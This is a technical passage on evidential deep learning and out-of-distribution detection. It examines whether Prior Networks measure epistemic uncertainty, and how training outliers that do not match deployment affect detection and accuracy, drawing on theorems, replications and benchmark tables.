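A joint score loses the distinction between ignorance and noise that Prior Networks were meant to provide. Either can produce a high score, so users can't tell from it whether labeling more images like the uncertain one would help. They would need a second score that measures only familiarity, such as mutual information, and would also have to check that it suits the loss.

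## Does the trained model measure epistemic uncertainty or only detect outliers?

The trained model mostly detects outliers. On familiar inputs, the best output under these losses is a flat Dirichlet plus a fixed amount of evidence, which the developers choose before training. More data doesn't change that amount, so total evidence doesn't measure how much the network still has to learn. Training on outliers makes it an estimate only of how likely an input is to come from the in-distribution data rather than from the outliers.

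### One loss behind several methods

Shen and colleagues show that many evidential losses are versions of a single one. Let $\mathbf e_y$ be the vector with a one at the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\,D\!\left[\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf 1+\beta\,\mathbf e_y),\,\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha(x))\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\,D\!\left[\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf 1),\,\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha(x))\right]$$

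where $D$ is the KL divergence in either order. With a positive outlier weight $\gamma$, this is the Prior Network loss of Malinin and Gales.

With $\gamma = 0$ and the reverse order, it also covers methods that use no outliers, such as Belief Matching and Posterior Networks. Their usual formula looks different. It is the expected cross-entropy under the predicted Dirichlet, plus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the flat one. But the log density of the target $\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf 1+\beta\,\mathbf e_y)$ is just $\beta\ln p_y$ plus a constant, so

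$$\mathrm{KL}\!\left[\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf 1+\beta\,\mathbf e_y)\right] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_y\right] + \mathrm{KL}\!\left[\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf 1)\right] + \text{constant}$$

Dividing by $\beta$ gives the usual formula, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Researchers had justified these losses in quite different ways, but the justifications do not affect what the network learns to output.

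The original evidential loss, from Sensoy and colleagues, fits less well because it exempts the correct class from the penalty on evidence. The version that Shen and colleagues include penalises evidence for every class.

On ID data, the best output under reverse KL averages the targets' concentrations, as it did for the blurred photographs. If $r_k$ is the true share of examples like $x$ with label $k$, the result is

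$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \beta\,r_k(x)$$

Bayesian updating on $n$ labelled examples gives the same expression with $n$ in place of $\beta$, so the loss has a hyperparameter where the sample size should be.

### Uncertainty that more data doesn't reduce

The table uses the earlier example of blurred photographs that show cats, dogs and foxes equally often. It compares someone who counts labels with an ideal network trained at $\beta = 100$.

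| Labelled photographs | Output from counting | Mutual information from counting (nats) | Mutual information of the network (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Dir(11, 11, 11) | 0.0297 | 0.0096 |
| 300 | Dir(101, 101, 101) | 0.0033 | 0.0096 |
| 3,000 | Dir(1001, 1001, 1001) | 0.0003 | 0.0096 |

The network is overconfident with 30 photographs and underconfident with 3,000. Its confidence matches the counts only at 100 photographs, because $\beta = 100$.

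Shen and colleagues tested whether evidential networks measure epistemic uncertainty by training several kinds on datasets of different sizes and measuring their average mutual information on held-out test data. Accuracy rose with more data, but mutual information stayed almost constant. The same happened on an artificial two-dimensional problem.

Individual images can differ from the average, so a network might still give less evidence to the photographs it has learned poorly. Nandy and colleagues found that misclassified photographs tend to get less evidence, which suggests that this happens to some extent. But this difference isn't part of the optimum, so whether it appears depends on how training goes.

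The measure of data uncertainty also varies with $\beta$, although it should depend only on the data. Photographs that always show a cat have zero true data uncertainty, but the ideal output, Dir($\beta+1$, 1, 1), has an expected data entropy of 0.47 nats when $\beta$ is 10, 0.10 when it is 100 and 0.015 when it is 1,000. Shen and colleagues found that the measure also varied with $\beta$ in trained networks.

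### One penalty per example

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) had already objected, in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, that these losses don't reward honest uncertainty. They proposed that, at a minimum, such losses should make the predicted distribution less uncertain on average as data accumulate and, in the limit, shrink it to a single point at the true class probabilities.

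They mostly reason about a coin, which avoids having to consider many different inputs. Without a penalty, the best prediction is always a single point, because cross-entropy and squared error are convex. Spreading belief over several values therefore always gives a higher average loss than predicting their mean. After seven heads in ten tosses, the learner would be certain that the chance of heads is exactly 70%.

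A penalty is a problem because it applies to every training example. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the prior counts once for the whole dataset, so its influence fades as data accumulate, but a penalty adds another copy of the prior with each new toss. With cross-entropy and $\lambda = 1$, the best output is Dir(1.7, 1.3) after either seven heads in ten tosses or 7,000 heads in 10,000. Bayesian updating from a flat prior gives Dir(8, 4) and Dir(7001, 3001), respectively.

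For a coin, setting $\lambda$ to one divided by the number of tosses recovers the Bayesian answer exactly. Bengs and colleagues consider lowering $\lambda$ as data accumulate, but object that the uncertainty would still come from outside the learner. Photographs pose a further difficulty, because the equivalent of the number of tosses is the number of training examples that are informative about a given photograph, which nobody knows.

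Shen and colleagues point out an error in the 2022 proofs. According to one theorem, if $\lambda$ is positive but too small, the best prediction is still a single point. The proof takes the differential entropy of a single point to be zero, but it is minus infinity. A single point therefore incurs an infinite penalty at any positive $\lambda$, and the theorem is false. The same mistake affects the proof that a large $\lambda$ prevents convergence to the truth. That conclusion is still correct, and it extends to any fixed positive $\lambda$, because the optimum $1+\beta r_k$ has finite precision however much data there is.

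The simulation in the 2022 paper doesn't support the paper's claim about sample size either. For a fair coin with $\lambda = 1$, the entropy of the best prediction fell from 9.6 bits after ten tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000, where a flat distribution has about 10 bits and a single point has none. Most of the figures match a loss that counts the penalty once for the whole dataset. With squared error, such a loss gives roughly a bell curve with variance $\lambda/2N$ after $N$ tosses. At $N = 100$ that curve has an entropy of 8.19 bits, and the simulation's average was 8.189. With one penalty per toss, the entropy would have stayed close to 9.96 bits throughout. The simulation therefore seems to show ordinary Bayesian updating, in which uncertainty shrinks with more data.

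So the claim is right for the losses that evidential networks use, but its support comes from the later derivation and experiment. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, still cites the 2022 paper for the claim.

### What labels can't reveal

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) examines whether a better loss could fix this. For ordinary class probabilities, cross-entropy is strictly proper, which means that someone who believes there is a 70% chance of a cat minimises their expected loss only by reporting 70%. The paper asks whether any loss has the same property for a distribution over class probabilities.

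None can if it depends only on the reported distribution and the observed label. Suppose a person's real belief is a distribution $Q$ whose mean is $\bar{\mathbf p}$. If they report $\hat Q$, the loss they expect is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf p\sim Q}\sum_{k} p_k\,L(\hat Q, k) = \sum_{k} \bar p_k\,L(\hat Q, k)$$

The expected loss depends on the real belief only through its mean. Someone who believes Dir(1, 1, 1) and someone who believes Dir(34, 34, 34) therefore expect the same loss from every report. The same reports are best for both of them, so the loss can't give both a reason to be honest.

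The theorem in the 2023 paper also rules out losses for which an honest report only ties for best, provided that the loss meets either of two conditions. This part of the theorem is too strong. With two classes, the squared error $(1-\hat p_y)^2$ of the mean prediction meets one of the conditions, yet an honest report always minimises its expected value, tied with every other report that has the same mean. The practical conclusion still stands, because a loss that doesn't distinguish between these reports is no use for measuring uncertainty.

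Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Each label is sampled from the input's class probabilities, but learning a distribution over those probabilities would require samples of the probabilities themselves. Such samples can't exist, because each input has only one true set of class probabilities. They conclude that learning this distribution has to start from a prior, which then influences how much uncertainty the model outputs.

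Shen and colleagues reply that evidential methods use a different kind of loss, which matches a target distribution by KL divergence. This reply works for methods that first build a meaningful target, for instance from the disagreements within an ensemble. It fails for the standard losses because their target for a photograph depends only on its label. The KL divergence is then just another function of the report and the label, so the argument still applies.

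### A test by retraining

If no true second-order distribution exists, a critic needs another standard to compare the network with. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, suggest training an ordinary classifier many times, each time on a new training set of the same size and from the same source as the original, and recording each prediction for an input $x$. They call the resulting spread of predictions the reference distribution. An evidential network should output something close to it.

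They tried this on a problem with one input variable and two classes, where the true probability of the positive class varied between 0.5 and 0.9. The training inputs covered only half of the test range. They obtained the reference distribution by retraining 100 times and compared it with evidential networks trained on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

When the loss averaged the prediction error over the predicted distribution and had no penalty, the networks were almost certain everywhere. The concentrations were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. An entropy penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$ widened the networks' 95% intervals, but the intervals still differed substantially from the reference, most of all where there were no training data. Values of $\lambda$ up to 0.5 made little difference to this pattern.

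Jürgens and colleagues explain the penalty by rewriting it as a constraint. Minimising the prediction error plus a penalty is equivalent to minimising the prediction error alone while holding the total uncertainty over all training examples fixed, which they call an "uncertainty budget". Strictly, the constraint only caps the network's total certainty, but minimising the prediction error pushes the total up to that cap. The value of $\lambda$ therefore sets the total uncertainty, and the network can only distribute it among the examples.

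Their theorem about the penalty states only that, for any source of data, the network's output differs from the reference for at least one value of $\lambda$ and one input. This leaves open whether a well-chosen $\lambda$ could make them match. The optimum derived by Shen and colleagues shows that the output at a fixed $\lambda$ doesn't narrow as the dataset grows. The reference normally does, and when it does, no single $\lambda$ can be right for every sample size.

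The theorem covers penalties on training inputs, not on outliers. It is still relevant to Prior Networks trained with reverse KL, because their target for in-distribution photographs is equivalent to a penalty on training inputs with $\lambda = 1/\beta$.

Retraining is an imperfect standard too, and Jürgens and colleagues don't present the reference distribution as the true epistemic uncertainty. It depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser. It can also be sharply peaked when the models have learned nothing about the kind of input they are given, for example if all 100 retrained pet classifiers label an X-ray "cat". *Position* makes a related criticism of second-order methods in general. These methods estimate how much predictions vary but leave out bias, the error that all the retrained models share.

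### What the outliers add

Outliers add information that class labels don't provide, because the developers know whether each training input came from the ID data or the outlier collection. A loss can therefore reward a network for correctly estimating $q(x)$, the probability introduced earlier that $x$ came from the ID data. This probability determines the ideal total evidence, $\beta q(x)$. Without the outlier term, the target is $\beta$ wherever there are training data, and there is no target elsewhere.

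The argument about Dir(1, 1, 1) and Dir(34, 34, 34) therefore doesn't apply to this part of the output. Total evidence now has a correct value, and more data helps the network learn it. However, that value shows where the input came from, not how accurately the network has learned the class probabilities.

This is why Shen and colleagues describe evidential networks as energy-based outlier detectors. Like the energy loss of Liu and colleagues, a Prior Network's loss rewards accurate class probabilities, high precision on ID data and low precision on outliers. With three classes and $\beta = 100$, the target precision is 103 on ID data and 3 on outliers, which corresponds to energies of about −4.6 and −1.1. However, the energy loss puts no upper limit on precision for ID data, while reverse KL weakly pulls it back if it exceeds the target.

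Shen and colleagues tested whether the Dirichlet mathematics matters by replacing the reverse KL loss on labelled data with the squared error between the logarithms of the predicted and target concentrations. The networks detected unfamiliar and ambiguous images about as well as before. In theory, the two losses differ where classes overlap. For the blurred photographs, the squared error is lowest at a concentration of about 4.7 per class, while reverse KL is lowest at 34.3. Benchmarks with few ambiguous photographs would hardly reveal this difference, so the experiment shows that the KL loss is unnecessary for detection, but not for separating ignorance from noise.

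The outlier term can't make evidence depend on how much relevant training data the network has seen. Suppose the training set contains only five photographs of a rare hairless breed, three labelled "cat" and two mistakenly labelled "dog", and that the network can't tell them apart. If no outlier resembles them, $q$ is one and the ideal output is Dir(61, 41, 1). That would be right for 100 photographs with the same proportions of labels, but counting the five actual labels gives Dir(4, 3, 1).

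The model can also make the reverse mistake, because ID photographs that resemble the outliers lose evidence no matter how many of them are correctly labelled. Collecting more labelled data in the same proportions doesn't restore the evidence, since $q$ depends on the relative densities of the two sources, not their sizes.

Trained networks also don't reliably reach the ideal values. When Shen and colleagues trained reverse KL Prior Networks, the training and validation losses fluctuated significantly, which they attribute to a conflict between the ID and outlier terms. They selected the version of each network to keep by validation accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which class has the most evidence, so this choice doesn't control the total evidence.

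### Whether a ranking is enough

One defence is that these problems don't matter for OOD detection. Jürgens and colleagues accept that detection needs only relative uncertainty, and think this probably explains why evidential networks do well at it. For example, an operator who sends the least familiar 1% of photographs to a person needs the model to rank the photographs correctly, whatever the scale of its scores. Shen and colleagues also consider evidential networks usable as detectors.

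The defence is sound for that purpose, but not for every use of a ranking. Someone choosing which photographs to label next would want the hairless cats near the top of the list. An ideal Prior Network gives them the same total evidence as any other ID photograph, so sorting by evidence wouldn't find them. *Position* adds that good detection scores are a weak sign of good uncertainty estimates, since the scores also depend on the particular shift between the ID and test data.

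Another defence starts from the definitions. Malinin and Gales separate distributional uncertainty, which comes from a mismatch between the input and the training data, from model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the network's weights $\theta$ given the dataset $\mathcal D$. The full prediction averages over both:

$$P(y\mid x,\mathcal D) = \iint P(y\mid\mathbf p)\;p(\mathbf p\mid x,\theta)\;p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\;d\mathbf p\,d\theta$$

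A Prior Network uses a single set of weights instead of averaging over $\theta$, which saves computation. But this leaves out $p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)$, the factor that should narrow with more data. On this reading, nothing makes the evidence on familiar inputs grow with the dataset, because a familiar input matches the training data however many examples there are.

Shen and colleagues don't accept this. They count distributional uncertainty as a kind of epistemic uncertainty, which by definition should vanish on familiar inputs as the training data grow without limit. They also argue that distributional uncertainty is undefined without a distribution over weights, so developers have to make up a target for it.

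This dispute is partly about what "distributional uncertainty" means. If it means only mismatch between an input and the training data, a constant low score on ID data is correct, and it is harmless that the score never reaches zero. But then a low score can't show that the network has learned the class probabilities well. Malinin and Gales suggest using the distinction to decide whether to collect more data, but under this definition that works only for inputs unlike the training set.

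More recent work mostly accepts the criticism or sets it aside. Pandey and colleagues describe high uncertainty far from the training data as an intentional feature of evidential learning, and study how the networks train rather than what the uncertainty means. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to people's clicks on ranked results, concedes that its training doesn't converge on the right shape of distribution, but treats the output as a useful proxy. It uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point, so the spread of its predictions depends partly on when training stops.

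*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) argues that existing second-order methods rest on heuristic interpretations of epistemic uncertainty. It instead derives a training objective from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing incomplete knowledge. The network still outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which approximates the possibilistic result.

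## What happens when the training outliers do not match deployment?

A network trained on outliers can still make confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs that don't resemble those outliers, sometimes more confident than on its own training data. Training on a broad set of outliers can also make a network less accurate on valid inputs that look unusual. Neither failure is inevitable, and in several experiments, training on one kind of outlier helped a network detect quite different kinds, most clearly when the in-distribution data were narrow, such as photographs of apple leaves.

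### Outliers on one side only

Take an invented example in which a single number, $x$, describes each photograph, say its brightness compared with an ordinary one. The labelled photographs of cats, dogs and foxes are all at $x = 0$, and the training outliers are all at $x = 10$. Training has gone perfectly, so the precision is 103 on the labelled photographs and 3 on the outliers. If the logarithm of the precision is a straight line in $x$, then

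$$\ln S(x) = \ln 103 - \frac{x}{10}\,\ln\frac{103}{3}$$

The precision falls by a factor of about 34 for every ten units to the right and rises by the same factor for every ten units to the left. A dark photograph at $x = -10$, where there were no training outliers, therefore gets a precision of $103^2/3$, or about 3,536. The network assigns over 3,500 units of evidence to a photograph unlike any in its training data, compared with 100 units for a typical cat.

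This problem doesn't show up in the training loss because the loss has no term at $x = -10$. The outliers also made the problem worse. Without them, the network could have had a precision of 103 everywhere, which is still too high for the dark photograph but 34 times lower than with them.

The straight line is actually the best case for a linear classifier. If each logit is a linear function of $x$ and each concentration is $e^{z_k}$, then $\ln S$ is a convex function of $x$, so its value at 0 is at most the average of its values at −10 and 10. Rearranging gives

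$$S(-10) \ge \frac{S(0)^2}{S(10)}$$

Any such classifier must have a precision of at least 3,536 on the dark photograph. Lowering the precision on the outliers raises this bound. If the precision at $x = 10$ were 1, the bound would be 10,609.

Deep networks usually end in a linear layer, so the same inequality applies to the features entering that layer. If the features of a typical cat lie midway between those of an outlier and those of a new input, the network must assign the new input more precision than the cat. Earlier layers can avoid this by giving dark and bright photographs similar features, but without dark outliers in training, no term in the loss trains them to do so.

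Adding outliers at $x = -10$ fixes the failure in this example, because the network can then learn $|x|$ as a feature and lower the precision on both sides. Real photographs can differ from the training data in far too many directions for us to add outliers in all of them.

### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove a related effect at large distances in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, which Liu and colleagues cite. They show that if you multiply almost any input $x$ to a network of rectified linear units by a growing factor $t$, the highest class probability tends to one.

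The proof uses the fact that these networks divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, within which every logit is a linear function plus a constant. The regions are convex, so the path traced by $tx$ can't leave a region and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many, the path must eventually stay in one for good. From there on, the logits are

$$z_k(tx) = t\,s_k + a_k$$

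where the slopes $s_k$ depend on the direction of $x$. The logit with the largest slope pulls away from the others, so its softmax probability approaches one. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear part in that region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

The theorem covers class probabilities, but precision can behave differently. If the concentrations are $e^{z_k}$, the precision grows without limit when the largest slope is positive and shrinks to zero when every slope is negative. In the brightness example, it shrinks to the right and grows to the left. Training on outliers therefore has to make every slope negative in every direction where unfamiliar inputs might lie. An evidential network with $\alpha_k = 1 + e^{z_k}$ would then approach the flat Dirichlet, with equal class probabilities.

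The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues tested the idea by scaling up random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. For a plain CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1. They then trained a network to have low confidence on noise images, including the image near each one on which its confidence was highest. This raised the median factor to 45.3, but enough scaling still produced 99.9% confidence. For CIFAR-100, the median factor was 9.9 with or without this training.

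They also clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values and measured what share still received more than 95% confidence. Training on noise reduced that share from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only from 99.9% to 50.2% for house numbers.

Hein and colleagues conclude that only changing the architecture can remove the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) does this by adding a specially constructed extra class. It proves that confidence can't become arbitrarily high, and that in rectified linear networks the extra class dominates the original ones far from the data. The guarantee applies to distant inputs, so it doesn't ensure that a CIFAR-10 network will identify a nearby CIFAR-100 photograph as out-of-distribution.

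### From one kind of outlier to another

Hein and colleagues also tested whether training on noise helps a network detect real images. Half of their outliers were training images with the pixels shuffled and half were uniform noise. They blurred all of them, stretched the contrast, and penalised the highest class probability. The AUROC figures, in per cent, compare a plain network with one trained on these outliers, without the search for nearby high-confidence images:

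| Trained on | Test images | Plain network | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise of the same kind | 82.7 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 85.0 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 87.2 | 86.4 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 96.0 |
| House numbers | Classrooms | 94.5 | 98.4 |
| MNIST digits | Pictures of clothes | 97.2 | 99.4 |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | 88.3 | 89.5 |

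Training on noise helped the CIFAR-10 network detect house numbers, perhaps because those images are smooth and blurry like the noise, but it didn't help with other photographs. The same kind of noise helped the house-number network, which had trained on much narrower data, detect both classrooms and CIFAR-10 photographs. The digit network improved least on letters, which look most like its training data.

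*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a more direct test of mismatch. A network learned to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra outlier class, and was then tested on the other classes of CIFAR-100. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which the paper describes as closer to the in-distribution classes.

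The paper measured similarity by comparing the class names in a language model, which can mislead. The mouse in CIFAR-100 is an animal, but the word is also close to "keyboard" because it can mean a computer mouse. The paper also used only two classes of outliers, far fewer than anyone would use in practice, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that more varied outliers improve detection. The experiment therefore shows how the method fails, but not how often it fails with a large collection of outliers.

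### A replication with much worse results

Shen and colleagues trained the reverse KL Prior Network again with the outliers that Malinin and Gales had used, and got much worse results. They compared it with Belief Matching, whose loss is in theory the same without the outlier term. The AUROC figures, in per cent, use mutual information as the score and are averages over five runs:

| Trained on | Training outliers | Test images | Prior Network | Belief Matching, no outliers |
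|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 72.6 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Pictures of clothes | 79.8 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 74.0 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | House numbers | 74.8 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Pictures of clothes | 73.1 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet | 61.6 | 71.4 |

The 25-point gap on house numbers must come mainly from how the networks were built and trained, even though CIFAR-100 contains nothing like house numbers. Malinin and Gales used the same training data, outliers and test images, so the mismatch was the same in both experiments, but they reported 98.2% rather than 72.6%.

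The last row supports the same conclusion. Its test images came from the same collection as the training outliers, so there was little mismatch, but the Prior Network was still ten points behind the method trained without outliers.

Mismatch may explain part of the gap. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the Prior Network was 25 points behind on house numbers but 13 behind on TinyImageNet, whose photographs look more like the training outliers from CIFAR-100. However, it was only 14 behind on pictures of clothes, which look nothing like CIFAR-100.

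Shen and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in architecture, mainly batch normalisation. During training, this standard component rescales each internal feature using its mean and spread over the current batch of images. After training, it uses stored averages from training instead. OOD detection improved when Shen and colleagues removed the batch normalisation layers from two kinds of network.

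One possible reason is that batches of labelled photographs and batches of outliers have different averages. If training processes them separately, normalisation removes part of this difference. In deployment, normalisation uses the same stored averages for both kinds of image, so the features have values that the later layers weren't trained on. Mixed batches would avoid this problem, so its effect would depend on how each research group batched its data.

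The conflict between the two halves of the loss may also have contributed. CIFAR-10 includes cats and lorries, while CIFAR-100 includes leopards and pickup trucks. Until the network can tell these similar classes apart, a training step on a lorry raises the evidence for anything with wheels, and a step on a pickup truck lowers it. Shen and colleagues used an outlier weight of $\gamma = 5$ for the CIFAR-10 network. With this weight, if a feature is equally common in both datasets, the ideal evidence for an image the network recognises only by that feature is a sixth of the target.

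Even a network that resolves this conflict may do so with details peculiar to CIFAR-100, which needn't help with house numbers.

### Valid inputs that look unusual

The opposite mismatch occurs when the deployed model receives valid inputs that resemble the training outliers more than the labelled data. For example, a useful classifier should usually recognise a cat photographed in fog, even if the photograph looks more like the training outliers.

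*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared two versions of one network, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and one trained with Outlier Exposure on small photographs of other objects, averaging results over three runs. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of the six test sets with new classes, which included textures, scenes and house numbers. It didn't improve detection of MNIST digits, probably because they differ so much from natural photographs.

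The accuracy tests used images of the same classes from two other collections, and CIFAR-10 images altered in 15 ways, including blur, snow and heavy compression. Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on these images by over 10 points, and also significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

The penalty may make a classifier less accurate because it reduces the influence of features that valid images share with outliers, and the network may need those features when others are missing. Lower confidence doesn't by itself reduce accuracy, since the predicted class depends only on which logit is largest.

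Suppose a network recognises a cat by its overall shape and its fur. Shape puts the "cat" logit 2 above the "dog" logit, and fur adds another 3. Many outliers have similar shapes but different fur, so the penalty reduces the contribution of shape to 0.2. On a clear photograph, the lead falls from 5 to 3.2 and the answer stays the same. If blur hides the fur, the original network has a lead of 2 and the penalised network has a lead of 0.2. A further disturbance that shifts the difference by 0.5 towards "dog" then changes only the penalised network's answer.

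Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) report a similar drawback across several methods in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They compared a plain classifier with networks trained to detect outliers, using methods such as Outlier Exposure, the energy loss and POEM. All the existing detection methods made more errors than the plain classifier on noisy or corrupted images. Even slight noise lowered the accuracy of some by about 15 points.

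They also prove a bound that links the two goals. A simpler bound of the same form starts from $\delta(x)$, the amount by which the Outlier Exposure penalty exceeds its minimum. Let $d$ be the largest amount by which the average disagreement between any two networks can be greater on the shifted valid inputs than on the OOD inputs. Disagreement here means the total variation distance between their class probabilities, which runs from zero to one. Then

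$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{shifted}}\left[-\ln\hat p_y\right] \;\ge\; 1-\frac1K-\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\delta(x)}-d$$

The argument has three steps.

1. The cross-entropy $-\ln \hat p_y$ is at least $1-\hat p_y$, which is the distance between the prediction and the right answer.
2. An even split is at a distance of $1-1/K$ from the right answer, so a prediction close to an even split must be far from the right answer.
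3. If predictions on OOD inputs are close to an even split, predictions on the shifted inputs can be at most $d$ further from one, on average.

If a network splits its probability exactly evenly among ten classes on every OOD input, its average cross-entropy on shifted images is at least $0.9-d$. If $d$ were zero, this lower bound would equal the loss from giving the right class a probability of about 41%.

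The bound provides weaker support than the experiments do. A network that can easily tell foggy cats from outliers can treat the two quite differently, so $d$ is close to one and the bound is uninformative. Zhang and colleagues argue that $d$ is limited in practice because OOD inputs are so diverse that some closely resemble valid ones. That is plausible for broad outlier sets, but they would have to measure $d$ to show that the bound matters for a given network.

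The bound also applies to confidence rather than accuracy. A network that always gives the right class a probability of 11% and each of the other nine classes slightly less has a high cross-entropy but classifies every input correctly. The loss of accuracy therefore needs a separate explanation, such as the reduced influence of shared features.

Zhang and colleagues argue that training with the energy penalty has a similar effect to training for an even split, though the penalty doesn't require one. It lowers the largest logit most, which narrows the gaps between the classes' logits.

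For a Prior Network, the ideal output keeps the classes in the right order even where the evidence is low, because the evidence for each class is $\beta\,q\,r_k$. The network would then give unnecessary warnings instead of wrong answers. If an operator sent every low-evidence photograph to a person, that person would have to check many foggy photographs of cats. Trained networks often fall short of this ideal, so they may also lose accuracy.

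### Valid images among the outliers

Outlier collections often contain images from the classifier's own classes. Collections gathered from the web usually do, and removing these images by hand is expensive (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*).

The harm depends on how these images differ from the labelled ones. If they come from the same distribution, they lower the ideal evidence on in-distribution photographs but leave the ranking of inputs unchanged, as with the unlabelled stream of Katz-Samuels and colleagues.

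Usually the images show the labelled classes but come from a different source. Suppose the labelled cats are from CIFAR-10 and the outliers include cats from TinyImageNet. The loss then penalizes low confidence on the CIFAR-10 cats and any confidence on the TinyImageNet cats, and the network can only reduce both penalties by learning how the two datasets differ in sharpness, framing or compression. The density of labelled data is close to zero at the TinyImageNet cats, so the ideal evidence there is too. More training data from the same two sources would only make the network better at rejecting these cats.

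Peng and colleagues use a benchmark that reveals this behaviour. The labelled data are CIFAR-10, the unlabelled data are TinyImageNet, and the test images come from six other datasets. Test images of CIFAR-10 classes count as in-distribution (ID), so a network that rejects everything from another dataset scores poorly. The table gives percentages averaged over the six test sets. The false-positive rate again uses the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

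| Training | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 92.9 | 46.0 |
| Outlier Exposure, unfiltered outliers | 88.9 | 50.5 |
| Filtered outliers, with further changes | 97.5 | 13.1 |

Training on unfiltered outliers gave an AUROC four points lower than training without outliers. This difference is only suggestive, because the Outlier Exposure figure comes from a separate comparison with earlier methods, and the training may have differed.

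The filter in the last row sorts the unlabelled images by energy. It adds images that look clearly in-distribution to the labelled data with their predicted labels, uses images that look clearly unfamiliar as outliers, and discards the rest. The method also adds a loss that separates the two groups in feature space, then retrains the network on the selected images. When Peng and colleagues left the outlier penalty out of this retraining, the AUROC was still 95.7%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the other changes, including the additional labelled images.

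Filtering can also hurt performance. With a looser threshold for accepting images as in-distribution and a very strict one for outliers, the AUROC fell to 73.5%, far below that of the network trained only on labelled data. A filter that relies on the network's own confidence can add wrongly labelled images to the training set, and the network then learns those wrong labels.

### Apple leaves

Most of these experiments use small standard datasets, and tests in applied fields are scarce. In one, on the translation detector of Hofmann and colleagues, web sentences helped with news and the Koran but not with legal text. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tests a classifier of apple leaf diseases, and its results mostly favour training on outliers.

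The data were 15,675 photographs in five classes, one for healthy leaves and one for each of four diseases. All the networks started from a network trained on ImageNet. For outliers, Shah used 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside the standard ImageNet classes that tend to fool ImageNet classifiers. The test images were cars, textures and flowers, none of which appeared among the outliers. Accuracy is the average over the five classes, the other columns give AUROC, and all values are percentages.

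| Training | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class, no outliers | 94.2 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy loss | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra class for outliers | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Unlabelled mixture, about half leaves | 91.6 | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |

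The training outliers transferred well to other kinds of images. A network trained with 1,600 photographs of miscellaneous objects as outliers could tell almost every car, texture and flower from an apple leaf, and its accuracy on the leaves hardly changed.

Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound instead of a fair competitor because it uses labelled outliers. But Outlier Exposure and the energy loss use the same photographs and also treat them all as outliers. The extra-class network did start training from the ImageNet weights instead of the finished leaf classifier, which may explain some of its lead. It still belongs in the comparison and is the best evidence here that training on outliers can transfer.

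The figures for the plain network are less reliable. Its AUROC on flowers is 41.5% in the results table but 58% in the text, which is roughly what 41.5% becomes with the score's direction reversed. The table and the text agree for the energy loss, but its improvement over the plain network may be smaller than it looks.

A method can also have a good AUROC and still do poorly at a practical threshold. When the threshold accepted 95% of the leaves, the network trained with Outlier Exposure accepted 84.7% of the flowers as leaves, compared with 21.2% for the energy loss and 0.1% for the extra class. All three methods trained on the same outliers, so the choice of method mattered a great deal here.

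Human judgements of similarity were a poor guide to how hard unfamiliar images were to detect. Shah had expected cars to be easy and flowers to be hard, but for most methods the two were about equally hard, and textures were the easiest. Someone choosing outliers by eye could therefore misjudge which unfamiliar inputs the network already detects.

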